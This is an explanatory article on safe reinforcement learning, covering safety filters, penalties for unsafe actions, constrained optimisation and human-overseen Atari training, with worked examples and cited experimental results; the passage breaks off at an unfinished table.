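# Penalising and Replacing Unsafe Actions in Reinforcement Learning

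## How penalties and replaced actions change what an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The technique became famous through the Go program AlphaGo, and engineers have since applied it to driving, manufacturing, finance and healthcare. Because the agent finds out what an action does by trying it, it may wreck a robot or injure a bystander while learning.

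Two remedies for unsafe actions are common, and designers often combine them. One subtracts reward when the agent chooses an unsafe action. The other puts a safety filter between the agent and the world to check each action and execute a safe one in place of any unsafe one. A sound filter protects for as long as it runs, but many authors also expect the penalties to make the agent itself safe, so that it would keep behaving well with the filter switched off. This is the internalisation hypothesis. Whether it holds in a given case depends to a surprising degree on which action and which reward are recorded in the data the agent learns from.

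### The learning loop

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment, s, and chooses an action, a. The environment then moves to a next state, s′, and the agent receives a reward, r. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that takes in the state and gives a probability for each action. A run from a starting state to an end state is an episode, and the total reward of an episode is its return. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Most algorithms also discount rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. In an example from Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a final reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17.

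Many algorithms work through an intermediate quantity, the action value Q(s, a). It is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with accurate values can simply pick the action with the highest one. It has to estimate them from experience, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the update that the algorithm Q-learning applies after each step:

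Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The update moves the old estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. When the values are stored in a table, the update changes only the entry for the state and action in the record.

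The agent must also explore, or it would never discover that an untried action is better. Under a common rule, it takes the action it currently rates best 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. Q-learning works well with this kind of exploration because it is off-policy, meaning that it learns the value of the best action even when the agent takes a different one. It can also learn from records that a different policy produced. On-policy algorithms learn about the policy that is choosing the actions. One of them, Sarsa, uses the same update as Q-learning but replaces the maximum with the value of the next action taken. Another, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy's probabilities directly and assumes that the current policy generated the latest batch of experience. A safety filter violates that assumption when it replaces the policy's action.

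### Which actions count as unsafe

A violation is an actual breach of the safety requirement, such as a car going over a cliff. An unsafe action is one after which the agent can no longer rule out a violation, and it may come much earlier. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the cliff example to show this. The car has to slow down long before the edge, because beyond a certain point braking can't prevent the fall.

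In the second example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a water tank must stay below 100 litres. Its inlet valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The outflow may be zero, so opening the valve can add 6 litres before it can be closed. The filter they compute therefore forbids opening the valve at any level above 93 litres. At 94 litres, opening it is unsafe, even though any overflow would be seconds away and might never happen.

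*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how to identify unsafe actions when a model of the environment is available. The procedure starts with the set of states that are violations. It then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment could force the agent into the set, whatever the agent did, until there are no more to add. An action is safe if it is certain to lead to a state outside the final set. Such guarantees are often impossible, for example for a drone in gusty wind. An action can then be defined as unsafe if the risk of a violation within a fixed number of steps exceeds a chosen threshold, even assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards.

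Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, condense all this into a safety function φ. It takes a state and an action and returns one of two values:

φ(s, a) = 1 if the action is verified safe in that state, and 0 otherwise.

φ may return 0 for a harmless action if the check is too coarse to prove it safe, but it must never return 1 for an unsafe action. It returns 1 only if every state the action might lead to is safe and has at least one verified action. From a safe start, a sequence of verified actions therefore exists to the end of the episode. This guarantee depends on the model behind φ. If the model omits a hazard, φ can return 1 for an action that leads to it.

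### Replacement, projection and masking

With a filter in place, the policy outputs a proposed action and the environment receives an executed action. The filter intervenes when it makes the two differ, and the intervention rate is the share of steps on which this happens. Researchers who derive filters from logical specifications usually call them "shields", while *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) uses the term "run time assurance".

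Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods by how they alter the action. Action replacement executes the agent's proposed action if φ returns 1, and otherwise substitutes a known-safe action that need not resemble the proposed one. The substitute may come from a fail-safe controller, such as an emergency-braking routine, or be drawn at random from the verified actions.

Action projection executes the verified action closest to the one the agent proposed. If a robot proposes a speed of 1.4 metres per second and φ accepts anything up to 1.0, the robot moves at 1.0. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which is natural for speeds and steering angles but often meaningless for a choice between "open" and "close". Because projection moves every rejected proposal to the boundary of the safe set, the agent's experience includes far more boundary actions than its policy alone would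 produce.

Action masking restricts the policy to verified actions before it chooses, so the filter never has to correct anything. For a short list of actions, masking sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and φ rejects the first, the other two get probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that works this way, passing the agent a list of true-or-false entries at every training step.

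### Penalties and the learning record

An agent can receive a violation penalty when it breaches the safety requirement and an intervention penalty when the filter corrects its action. The intervention penalty can be constant or grow with the size of the correction. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano et al., 2024) gives each penalty its own weight, β for violations and α (not the learning rate) for corrections, and varies the two separately. If the filter works perfectly, the agent never commits a violation, so of the two penalties, only the intervention penalty can affect what it learns.

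What the agent learns from is a learning tuple, the record of state, action, next state and reward. After a correction somebody has to decide what to write in it. The next state and the task reward are always the ones that followed the executed action, since nothing else happened. The choice concerns the action and the penalty, and Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four possibilities, which they also compare in a benchmark:

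- The naive tuple holds the proposed action and the plain reward.
- The penalised tuple holds the proposed action, and the reward minus an intervention penalty. (Their own name for it is "adaption penalty".)
- The safe-action tuple holds the executed action and the plain reward.
- The fourth option, "both", stores a penalised tuple and a safe-action tuple for the same step.

The safe-action tuple records cause and effect most accurately, which is why *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* advises tying the reward to the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues warn that this tuple suits off-policy algorithms better than on-policy ones. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO would treat an action chosen by the filter as a sample of its own behaviour.

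### A worked example at a ledge

A constructed example with one state shows how each record affects learning. An agent stands at a ledge and can choose "stop" or "step", either of which ends the episode. "Stop" earns a reward of 1. "Step" would take the agent over the edge, which is a violation, and earn nothing. A filter replaces every proposed "step" with "stop". Because there is no next state, the update reduces to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × (r − Q(a)). Both values start at 0, and each moves towards the reward recorded for its action.

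When the agent proposes "step" and the filter executes "stop" instead, the naive tuple credits the resulting reward of 1 to "step". With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of "step" rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1. The value of "stop" also rises towards 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer stopping. If it breaks ties at random, it falls half the time once the filter is off. An agent that explores very little may choose more consistently without being any safer. The first action it tries gains a positive value, so it tries that action again, and about half of all training runs settle on "step". *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes the same mechanism, in which an action the filter blocks can look like a safe alternative because there are no negative rewards.

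None of this matters while the filter is running. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that the learned policy may well include unsafe proposals in this setting, but they see no harm in it because the filter maps each one to a safe action. They conclude that the filter has to stay. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) treats this as an advantage and argues for training a policy with no knowledge of the filter, then deploying it behind the same filter. This approach doesn't depend on the internalisation hypothesis.

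With the penalised tuple and an intervention penalty of 1, a proposed "step" is recorded with a reward of 1 − 1 = 0. Its value stays at 0 while the value of "stop" rises to 1, so the agent learns to stop and will still stop when the filter is removed. In this example, any penalty above zero would break the tie, because a corrected agent receives exactly the reward it could have had by stopping. A small penalty may not be enough when the filter's substitute action earns more than the agent could earn unaided, because the agent may still get more reward by being corrected.

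Replacing the intervention penalty with a violation penalty would change nothing here, because the filter prevents every fall and the records look just like the naive ones. If the filter is removed during training as well, a violation penalty of 1 does teach the agent to stop, since "step" now earns −1, but only after the agent has fallen at least once.

The safe-action tuple records "stop, reward 1" whatever the agent proposes. The value of "stop" rises to 1, while "step" is never updated and keeps its initial value. If that value was 0, the agent ends up stopping and will look well trained, though it has learned nothing about stepping. Programmers sometimes start all values high to encourage exploration. If the values started at 2, the agent would keep proposing "step", the filter would correct it every time, and the agent would fall in the first unfiltered episode. Q-learning uses the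 highest action value in the next state, so the error in this untested value would also spread to the value of every path that leads to the ledge.

Under masking, the agent can never choose "step", so that action remains just as untested. But masking stops the error from spreading, provided the maximum in the update also covers only verified actions, as in the masked version of Q-learning that Krasowski and colleagues describe.

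| Learning tuple | Record after a proposed "step" | Final value of "step" | Final value of "stop" | With the filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | "step", reward 1 | 1 | 1 | falls half the time |
| Penalised | "step", reward 0 | 0 | 1 | stops |
| Safe action | "stop", reward 1 | its initial value | 1 | depends on the initial value |
| Both | "step", reward 0, and "stop", reward 1 | 0 | 1 | stops |

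Algorithms that adjust probabilities directly have the same tie. Let p be the probability of proposing "step", given by a logistic function of a single parameter. The slope of the expected return with respect to that parameter is p(1 − p) times the difference between the recorded rewards for "step" and "stop". With the naive tuple, the difference is zero, so p stays at its initial value apart from random drift. With a penalty of 1, the slope is −p(1 − p), which lowers p, but more slowly as unsafe proposals become rarer. The slope is −0.25 when p is 0.5 and only about −0.01 when p is 0.01.

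A real agent can also propose many different unsafe actions. Suppose it chooses how far to move, and any move beyond the edge is replaced with "stop". Proposals to move ten centimetres too far and five metres too far then lead to the same executed action, next state and reward. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that this many-to-one mapping weakens the value estimates from which such agents learn. A constant intervention penalty marks every proposal beyond the edge as equally bad, so it doesn't show the agent which way to adjust. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction provides that direction, because smaller overshoots are penalised less.

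In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extended the standard model of reinforcement learning with a function that turns the policy's output into the action the environment receives, with no penalty for intervention. They then asked which policy various algorithms end up with. Q-learning, when it learns from executed actions, converges to the policy that would be best if nobody modified its actions. Methods that simply search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, adapt fully to the modification. Sarsa can do either, which contradicts earlier researchers' guess that the divide was between off-policy and on-policy algorithms. If Sarsa's update draws the next action from the policy's own output, it ignores the modification as Q-learning does. If the update uses the next executed action, Sarsa learns values that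 account for the modification.

Q-learning trained behind a filter can converge to the policy that is right without one, but this requires every pair of state and action to appear in the records often enough. A filter that always blocks "step" at the ledge keeps that pair out of the records, so the result does not guarantee internalisation there. A filter that occasionally allowed "step" would supply the missing experience, but the agent would fall each time.

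The ledge example uses a table, which keeps a separate entry for each state and action. In practice, a neural network often estimates all of these values with shared parameters, so training on a record from one ledge also changes the estimates for others. The agent can then learn about an eleventh ledge from penalties at ten others, but the network can also give "step" a value that no experience supports.

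### Three strengths of the internalisation hypothesis

The claim that penalties make an agent safe can mean different things, the weakest being that the agent proposes fewer unsafe actions while the filter is on. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) makes a version of this claim, arguing that punishing the policy for actions that lead to unsafe states should bias it away from them, so the filter interferes less over time. The direct test is to measure the intervention rate, ideally comparing it with the rate for an agent trained behind the same filter without the penalty. In the ledge example, the penalty reduces the rate from one half to zero.

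A stronger claim is that the agent commits fewer violations once the filter is removed. Testing this requires a filter-free evaluation, which runs the trained policy with the filter off and counts actual violations. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, penalise the agent for actions that trigger an intervention and derive safety guarantees for both training and deployment. Alshiekh and colleagues also consider punishing unsafe proposals, but warn that this does not guarantee a final policy free of them. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) likewise holds that a policy trained with a filter does not inherit the filter's guarantee. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Wagener and colleagues' guarantee applies to a particular rule for intervening and penalising, while Alshiekh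 and colleagues consider a punishment of unspecified size.

A low intervention rate does not show that an agent would be safe without the filter. Suppose the filter intervenes on 1 per cent of steps, independently from one step to the next, and each intervention prevents a crash. Without the filter, the agent's chance of completing a 100-step episode would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so it would crash in nearly two out of three episodes.

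The filter also affects which states the agent visits. Each correction steers the agent back towards familiar states, so its low rate of unsafe proposals is measured in those states. Its first uncorrected mistake may take it to a state it never visited in training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that an agent whose filter is switched off suddenly will be overly reliant on it, and proposes phasing the filter out gradually. With masking, the filter never corrects a proposal, so the number of corrections is zero however little the policy has learned.

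A cautious filter can also intervene constantly on a policy that would never have caused a violation, because φ may reject harmless actions. An agent that stands still has no interventions and no violations, so researchers also need to report the return and whether it includes penalties.

The strongest claim is that the agent learns something general about danger from the cases it was penalised for, and so avoids hazards the filter never flagged. To test this, experimenters have to hold back a kind of hazard during training, such as a second type of ledge that is missing from the filter's model, and then count violations there. The agent has never been penalised at that type of ledge, so any caution it shows there has to come from how its network generalises. The intervention rate cannot test the claim because it counts only what the filter flags, and would not change even if the agent walked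 off the second type of ledge every time. Evaluating the agent without the filter among familiar hazards cannot test it either, since this shows only how the agent behaves where penalties once applied.

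## Penalties without replacement: how large they must be

The simplest way to use a violation penalty is on its own, without a filter. This requires a way to detect violations after they happen, but no model of the environment or list of unsafe actions. Researchers have tried it on Atari agents, simulated drones and many other systems. Its weakness is that the penalty must outweigh any reward the agent gets from the unsafe action.

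Suppose a delivery robot can stay at its depot, which earns 0, or take a shortcut, which always earns 10 but causes a collision one time in ten. If each collision carries a penalty of C, the shortcut earns 10 − 0.1 × C on average. When C is 50, that average is 5, so a robot that has learned its task perfectly will still take the shortcut and collide on a tenth of its trips. Only a penalty above 100 makes the depot the better choice. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the probability of a violation, so rarer accidents need larger penalties. If the shortcut caused a collision once in a thousand trips, the penalty would have to exceed 10,000. Designers seldom know the gain or the probability before training.

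A filter with an intervention penalty avoids this problem. If the filter replaces the shortcut with staying at the depot, the robot never receives the 10. As in the ledge example, any penalty above zero then makes proposing the shortcut worse than choosing to stay at the depot. The robot also receives the penalty every time it proposes the shortcut, instead of one time in ten.

### A penalty that is provably large enough

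Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, proved how large a violation penalty has to be in a deterministic environment, where each action has only one possible outcome. They call a state irrecoverable if no violation has happened yet but every sequence of actions leads to one, as with the car that can no longer brake before the cliff. They assume that a violation follows within H* steps of entering any such state. After a violation, the agent stays in the unsafe state for ever and receives −C at every step. The optimal policy then always chooses safe actions if

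C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest task rewards possible in a single step, and γ is the discount factor.

The proof compares the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one. At best, the unsafe action earns r_max for H* steps and −C from then on, a discounted total of (r_max × (1 − γ^H*) − C × γ^H*) / (1 − γ). At worst, the safe action earns r_min forever, a total of r_min / (1 − γ). The bound follows from requiring the first total to be smaller than the second. The penalty is discounted by γ^H* because it can arrive as late as H* steps after the unsafe action, so a longer possible delay requires a larger C.

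For rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a lag of at most 10 steps, the per-step penalty C must exceed about 0.106. The agent receives this penalty at every step from the violation onward, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6 at the moment of the violation. With a lag of up to 100 steps, the single penalty would have to be about 173.

The required penalty also depends on the reward for ordinary safe behaviour. If every safe step in the 10-step example earned at least 0.1, a penalty of zero would satisfy the bound, because an agent that commits a violation already loses all its future reward. Simulated walking robots often receive a constant "alive bonus" of this kind. Thomas and colleagues removed it from their test tasks so that the task reward would not encode safety by itself.

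The theorem doesn't cover the delivery robot, because its collisions happen by chance. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to environments with chance outcomes. An action counts as safe if, with the best possible behaviour afterwards, the risk of ever reaching a violation is below p. An unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps with a probability of at least q. Raising the penalty now lowers the value of safe actions too, since they also sometimes lead to violations. The required penalty is a fraction with qγ^H − p in the denominator, so the formula works only if qγ^H is larger than p. Thomas and colleagues remark that q cannot exceed p, but in that case the denominator is negative and, if rewards are never below zero, no penalty satisfies their inequality. The argument therefore requires unsafe actions to be clearly riskier than safe ones. If p is 0.01, q is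 0.1 and the other numbers stay as in the 10-step example, the penalty C must exceed about 11.3 per step, more than a hundred times the deterministic figure.

Both results describe the optimal policy, which a neural network may not reach in a finite training run. In the experiments on four simulated robots, the training program calculated C from the rewards observed so far. When Thomas and colleagues instead tried several fixed values of C, larger penalties led to substantially fewer violations but slower progress on the task.

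### Constrained problems and the Lagrangian method

A designer can choose how much unsafe behaviour to tolerate and let the training program find the penalty. The task then becomes a constrained problem, in which each step has a reward and a cost. The cost is commonly 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The agent must maximise its expected return, J_R, while keeping its expected total cost, J_C, at or below a limit d. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, which allows several costs, each with its own limit.

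The Lagrangian method solves such problems with a penalty whose weight, λ, changes during training. The agent maximises J_R − λ × (J_C − d), and after each batch of experience the program updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (J_C − d))

Here J_C is the cost measured in the latest batch and η is a step size. The weight λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. PPO needs only a small code change. It normally adjusts the policy according to each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. The Lagrangian version subtracts from this advantage λ times a second one, calculated from costs.

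Suppose the delivery robot's designer allows 0.02 collisions per trip and sets η to 100. At first λ is 0 and the robot always takes the shortcut, so J_C is 0.1 and each update raises λ by 100 × (0.1 − 0.02) = 8. After 13 updates λ is 104, above the threshold of 100, and the robot stays at the depot. With no collisions, each update lowers λ by 2 until it drops below 100 and the robot takes the shortcut again. This cycle repeats, with the robot taking the shortcut in one update period out of five. Its average collision rate is then exactly the permitted 0.02, but at any given moment its policy is either to take the shortcut every time or never to take it.

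Real policies change more gradually, but they oscillate too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the policy violates the constraint when λ reacts too slowly. One remedy from control engineering is a PID controller, which sets λ using the current excess cost and its rate of change as well as the accumulated total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The controller reduced oscillation in simulated tasks, and its update rule includes the classic and PID rules as special cases.

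Even with better control of λ, the constraint limits only the average cost, so a robot with a limit of 0.02 may still collide on any given trip. Setting the limit to zero removes that allowance in principle, but under the basic rule λ can then never fall, because the measured cost is never negative. A run of bad luck early in training can therefore leave λ permanently high.

### Penalty sizes in experiments

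*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 on five simulated control problems, including a car following another car, a voltage converter and an oil pump. One group of agents never had a filter, a second trained without a filter but received one for deployment, and a third trained under action masking. The researchers repeated each training run ten times and tested each trained agent on 1,000 runs. They measured performance as a task cost, excluding the penalty.

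Unfiltered agents had the lowest task cost when the penalty was low, but they violated the safety requirement. Higher penalties reduced the violations without reliably eliminating them. In one problem, the agent has to keep a ball bouncing for 120 seconds, deciding every tenth of a second whether to hit it. Each hit costs 1 and losing the ball costs 1,000. The agent learned an efficient but still unsafe strategy with about 48 hits per run. One possible reason, based on the threshold calculation, is that a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing the ball has the same expected cost as a single hit, so the agent gains by skipping a hit whenever the added risk is smaller than that. Imperfect learning may also have contributed.

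The car-following problem gives some idea of how much unsafe behaviour remains under a small penalty. After 12,000 training episodes with a penalty of 10, the agent still needed an average of 13.5 interventions when Brorholt and colleagues switched on a filter that picked at random among the safe actions. Its task cost was 11,371, against 6,912 for the agent trained under masking. When the filter instead picked safe actions to minimise cost, the cost fell by only 5 per cent and interventions rose to 17.4. Brorholt and colleagues attribute the gap between the two agents to a conflict between the filter and a strategy learned without it. The masked agent had learned to do well within the filter's limits.

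With a large enough penalty, an unfiltered agent can become very safe. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained agents with penalties of 1 and 1,000 per unsafe step as baselines for their new method. They used two tasks in which following the path perfectly would break the safety rule. In one, a vehicle follows a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side of the centre, but it must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre. In the other, a quadrotor drone flies a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling.

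The researchers also tested two methods for constrained problems, a Lagrangian agent and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which builds the constraint into each policy update. Both had a cost limit of zero. For each method, they trained ten policies and ran each policy for 1,000 episodes. The tracking errors are averages over the middle half of the ten policies.

| Method | Vehicle: episodes without a violation | Vehicle: sideways error | Drone: episodes without a violation | Drone: position error |
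|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The reward formula explains why a penalty of 1 failed in the vehicle task. At the peak of a bend, a vehicle that stops at the edge of its lane is 0.7 metres from the path. The formula divides this error by 1.8, squares the result and multiplies it by 50, which lowers the reward at that step by about 7.6. The penalty for leaving the lane is only 1, so the agent gets more reward by breaking the rule.

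With a penalty of 1,000, none of the 10,000 test episodes contained a violation, but the sideways error was about twice as large. The agent still did part of its task, since a vehicle that ignored the bends and drove straight down the middle would have an even larger error of about 1.8 metres. In the drone task, about one episode in a thousand broke the rule, and the worst breach was 4 millimetres.

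These penalised policies ran without a filter, so their results are direct evidence that a penalty can make a policy itself safe among familiar hazards. Yun and colleagues' own method instead trains the policy with no penalty, using a filter that projects each action onto the safe set. When they removed the filter from the trained drone policy, the share of safe episodes fell to zero.

### A penalty in the reward or in the loss

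A penalty must also enter the learning algorithm in a form that can change the policy. Coursey and colleagues tested this on the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot that loses and regains legs during training. The robot earns reward for speed but must stay below 3.2 metres per second. Their algorithm combines PPO with elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to network weights that mattered in earlier tasks. In one version, they subtracted 5 from the reward for each step above the speed limit. In a second, they left the reward unchanged and added 5 times the cost to the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

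With the penalty in the reward, the average total cost was 393 and the final task reward was 1,631. With the penalty in the loss, the cost was 6,423 and the reward 2,037. The figures for the loss version, including the standard deviations, match those of the same algorithm with no penalty to the last digit. Coursey and colleagues suggest that the cost term was too weak beside the other parts of the loss, but even a weak penalty would have changed the figures at least slightly, so the results suggest a different explanation.

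The likely reason is that only the penalty in the reward affected how the network's weights were updated. A penalty in the reward lowers the advantage of the actions that led to speeding, so PPO makes those actions less probable. A cost recorded from the simulator is a fixed number that does not depend on the network's weights, so adding it to the loss does not change the gradient that training follows. If Coursey and colleagues added the recorded costs in this way, the second agent effectively had no penalty, and a larger weight would not have helped.

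### When the agent stops attempting the task

A penalty can also be too large. Suppose the delivery robot has a third option, a slow route that earns 5 and causes a collision once in a thousand trips. The slow route beats the shortcut once the penalty exceeds about 51. Above 5,000, however, even the slow route has a negative value, so the robot does best by never leaving the depot.

The range between 51 and 5,000 applies only to a robot that already drives well. A robot that is still learning might collide on one slow trip in ten. For that robot, the slow route is worth 5 − 0.1 × C, which is negative for any penalty C above 50. With a penalty of 100, it may learn to stay at the depot before it drives well enough to make the trip worthwhile, and it then gets almost no more driving experience.

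The second test by Coursey and colleagues looks like a case of this. A robot arm has to close a tap, push a button or shut a drawer without tipping a coffee mug that stands in the way. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 for a mug lying flat. They kept the penalty weight of 5 from the half-cheetah, where the penalty took at most 5 off the reward in a step. Here the penalty can take off 450, and each episode runs for all 500 steps even if the mug falls at the start. The penalty cut the average total cost from about 130,000 to 25,000, but the arm's success rate fell from 88 to 14 per cent.

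Adjusting the penalty weight automatically did not solve the problem. A Lagrangian version of PPO succeeded 12 per cent of the time. A version with a PID controller had the lowest cost, about 18,000, but succeeded only 1 per cent of the time. Its cost was probably low because the arm seldom reached for the tap and so seldom knocked over the mug. CPO kept a success rate of 85 per cent, but its cost was about 69,000.

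The tolerable penalty weight varies considerably even among standard benchmarks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of agents that adapt to new tasks without changing their network's weights, tested fixed penalty multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. Agents kept at least 75 per cent of the return they achieved with no multiplier up to a multiplier of 1 in a simple grid world, 10 in two other environments and 30 in the remaining two. The study then used these values as upper bounds on a self-adjusting multiplier, which prevents the runaway growth that a basic Lagrangian update allows.

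The penalty can also start mild and increase during training. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) describes a penalty that grows with the square of the amount by which the agent exceeds a limit, with a weight that rises as training proceeds. The agent can then learn the task before the penalty becomes severe, but it has less reason to avoid violations until then.

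### Learning from violations

An agent learns nothing from a violation penalty, however large, until a violation occurs. Before the delivery robot's first collision, every recorded trip by the shortcut has a reward of 10. About 35 per cent of robots would complete their first ten trips without a collision and so have no evidence against the shortcut. If collisions happened once in a thousand trips, the first would take a thousand trips on average, and a larger penalty would not make it happen sooner. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats unsafe actions as inherent to reinforcement learning, especially while the agent explores.

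Held and colleagues object that penalty methods are expected to produce safe behaviour only once training has converged, whereas a robot arm can do harm at any point before that. To make early violations less damaging, they cap the force of the arm's motors. They set the cap so that, multiplied by the estimated probability of a violation, it never exceeds a chosen damage limit. An arm that halves its estimated violation rate may therefore use twice the force. The arm still violates the safety requirement while learning, but with less force at first.

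Thomas and colleagues move some of the violations into simulation. Their agent learns a model of its environment and uses it to simulate the next 10 steps from states it has visited, so it can be penalised for a crash without actually crashing. In their experiments, it matched or exceeded the task performance of several agents without such a model, with a fraction of the violations. It still committed some violations, because it has to learn the model from real experience, which begins with random actions. An intervention penalty requires no crash, real or simulated, but somebody has to recognise the unsafe action before the agent carries it out.

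## Atari agents blocked and penalised by a human overseer

The simplest way to recognise an unsafe action in time is to have a person watch. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this on three Atari games. At each step, a human overseer saw the screen and the agent's proposed action. If the action looked catastrophic, the overseer sent a safe one to the game instead and replaced the reward with a penalty. The agent's record therefore differs from the penalised tuple only in that the penalty replaces the task reward earned by the safe action instead of reducing it.

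Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the overseer would not accept it under any circumstances, even from a beginner. For example, a learner driver may drive too slowly but may not hit a pedestrian. The overseer's decisions defined which actions were catastrophic, so nobody had to write a formula for them.

No one can watch an agent for tens of millions of frames, so humans oversaw only the start of training. Two of the researchers oversaw about 4.5 hours of slowed-down play and stored every state and proposed action with a label for whether they had blocked the action. They then paused the game and trained a classifier, the Blocker, to predict these labels from the screen image and the proposed action. The Blocker took over blocking and penalising for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal game speed.

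The Blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks the action if the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be low because blocking a harmless action does little damage, whereas missing a catastrophe means the Blocker has failed. Saunders and colleagues started with a threshold so low that the Blocker stopped many harmless actions, then raised it until the agent could learn the game. Unlike the verified safety function φ, the Blocker is not proven to block every unsafe action.

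### Three games

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | "Up" |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without the shot |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent chooses again |

The overseer can prevent any of these catastrophes with a correction at the last moment. In Pong, the overseer only had to see that the paddle was about to enter the forbidden zone and move it up, which takes no skill at the game. If the catastrophe had been losing a point, it would have been much harder to prevent, since the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

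The substitute action in Space Invaders keeps the agent's movement, so it is close to a projection. In Road Runner, the agent received a penalty for the blocked action and had to choose again until it proposed an acceptable one, as Saunders and colleagues explain in an appendix. The Blocker always allowed the action with the lowest score, so that at least one action remained available. This procedure resembles masking, except that the agent gets a record of its unsafe proposal.

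Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. When a human and then the Blocker oversaw them, agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues attached it to agents not used in its training, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

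In Space Invaders, the agent starts at the left of the screen. Once the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it could avoid the penalty. For many episodes it never went under the other two barriers, so the overseer had no examples to label there. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for those examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

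### Penalised but free to act

To find out whether the blocking mattered, Saunders and colleagues trained a second set of agents that received the penalty but were blocked by the human only in the first phase. After that, the agents could carry out catastrophic actions and were penalised when they did.

In Pong and Road Runner, the penalties were large enough by the kind of calculation in the previous section. They exceeded the best return of any agent by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so no reward the agent could get after a catastrophe would make up for the penalty. Space Invaders was a weaker test because the algorithm used there, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, clipped every reward to +1 or −1, and a penalty of 1 can't outweigh a whole episode of rewards.

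The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the three games. The blocked agents improved faster and had higher returns than the penalised agents. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the reward curves seem to include penalties, since Saunders and colleagues attribute large negative rewards in Road Runner to periods when the agent died quickly.

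### Why the agent kept trying

In Pong, the penalty for a catastrophic action outweighed any reward the agent could gain from it, yet the agent kept choosing such actions. Saunders and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that the policy picks actions at random according to their probabilities, so it will occasionally pick a very unlikely one. The second is that further training might be damaging what the agent had already learned.

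They tested this by counting how often the blocked agent attempted a catastrophe, which indicates how many it would have caused with the Blocker off. They could remove the randomness by making the policy deterministic, so that it always took its most probable action, and stop the training by setting the learning rate to zero.

| Attempted catastrophes per episode | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
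|---|---|---|
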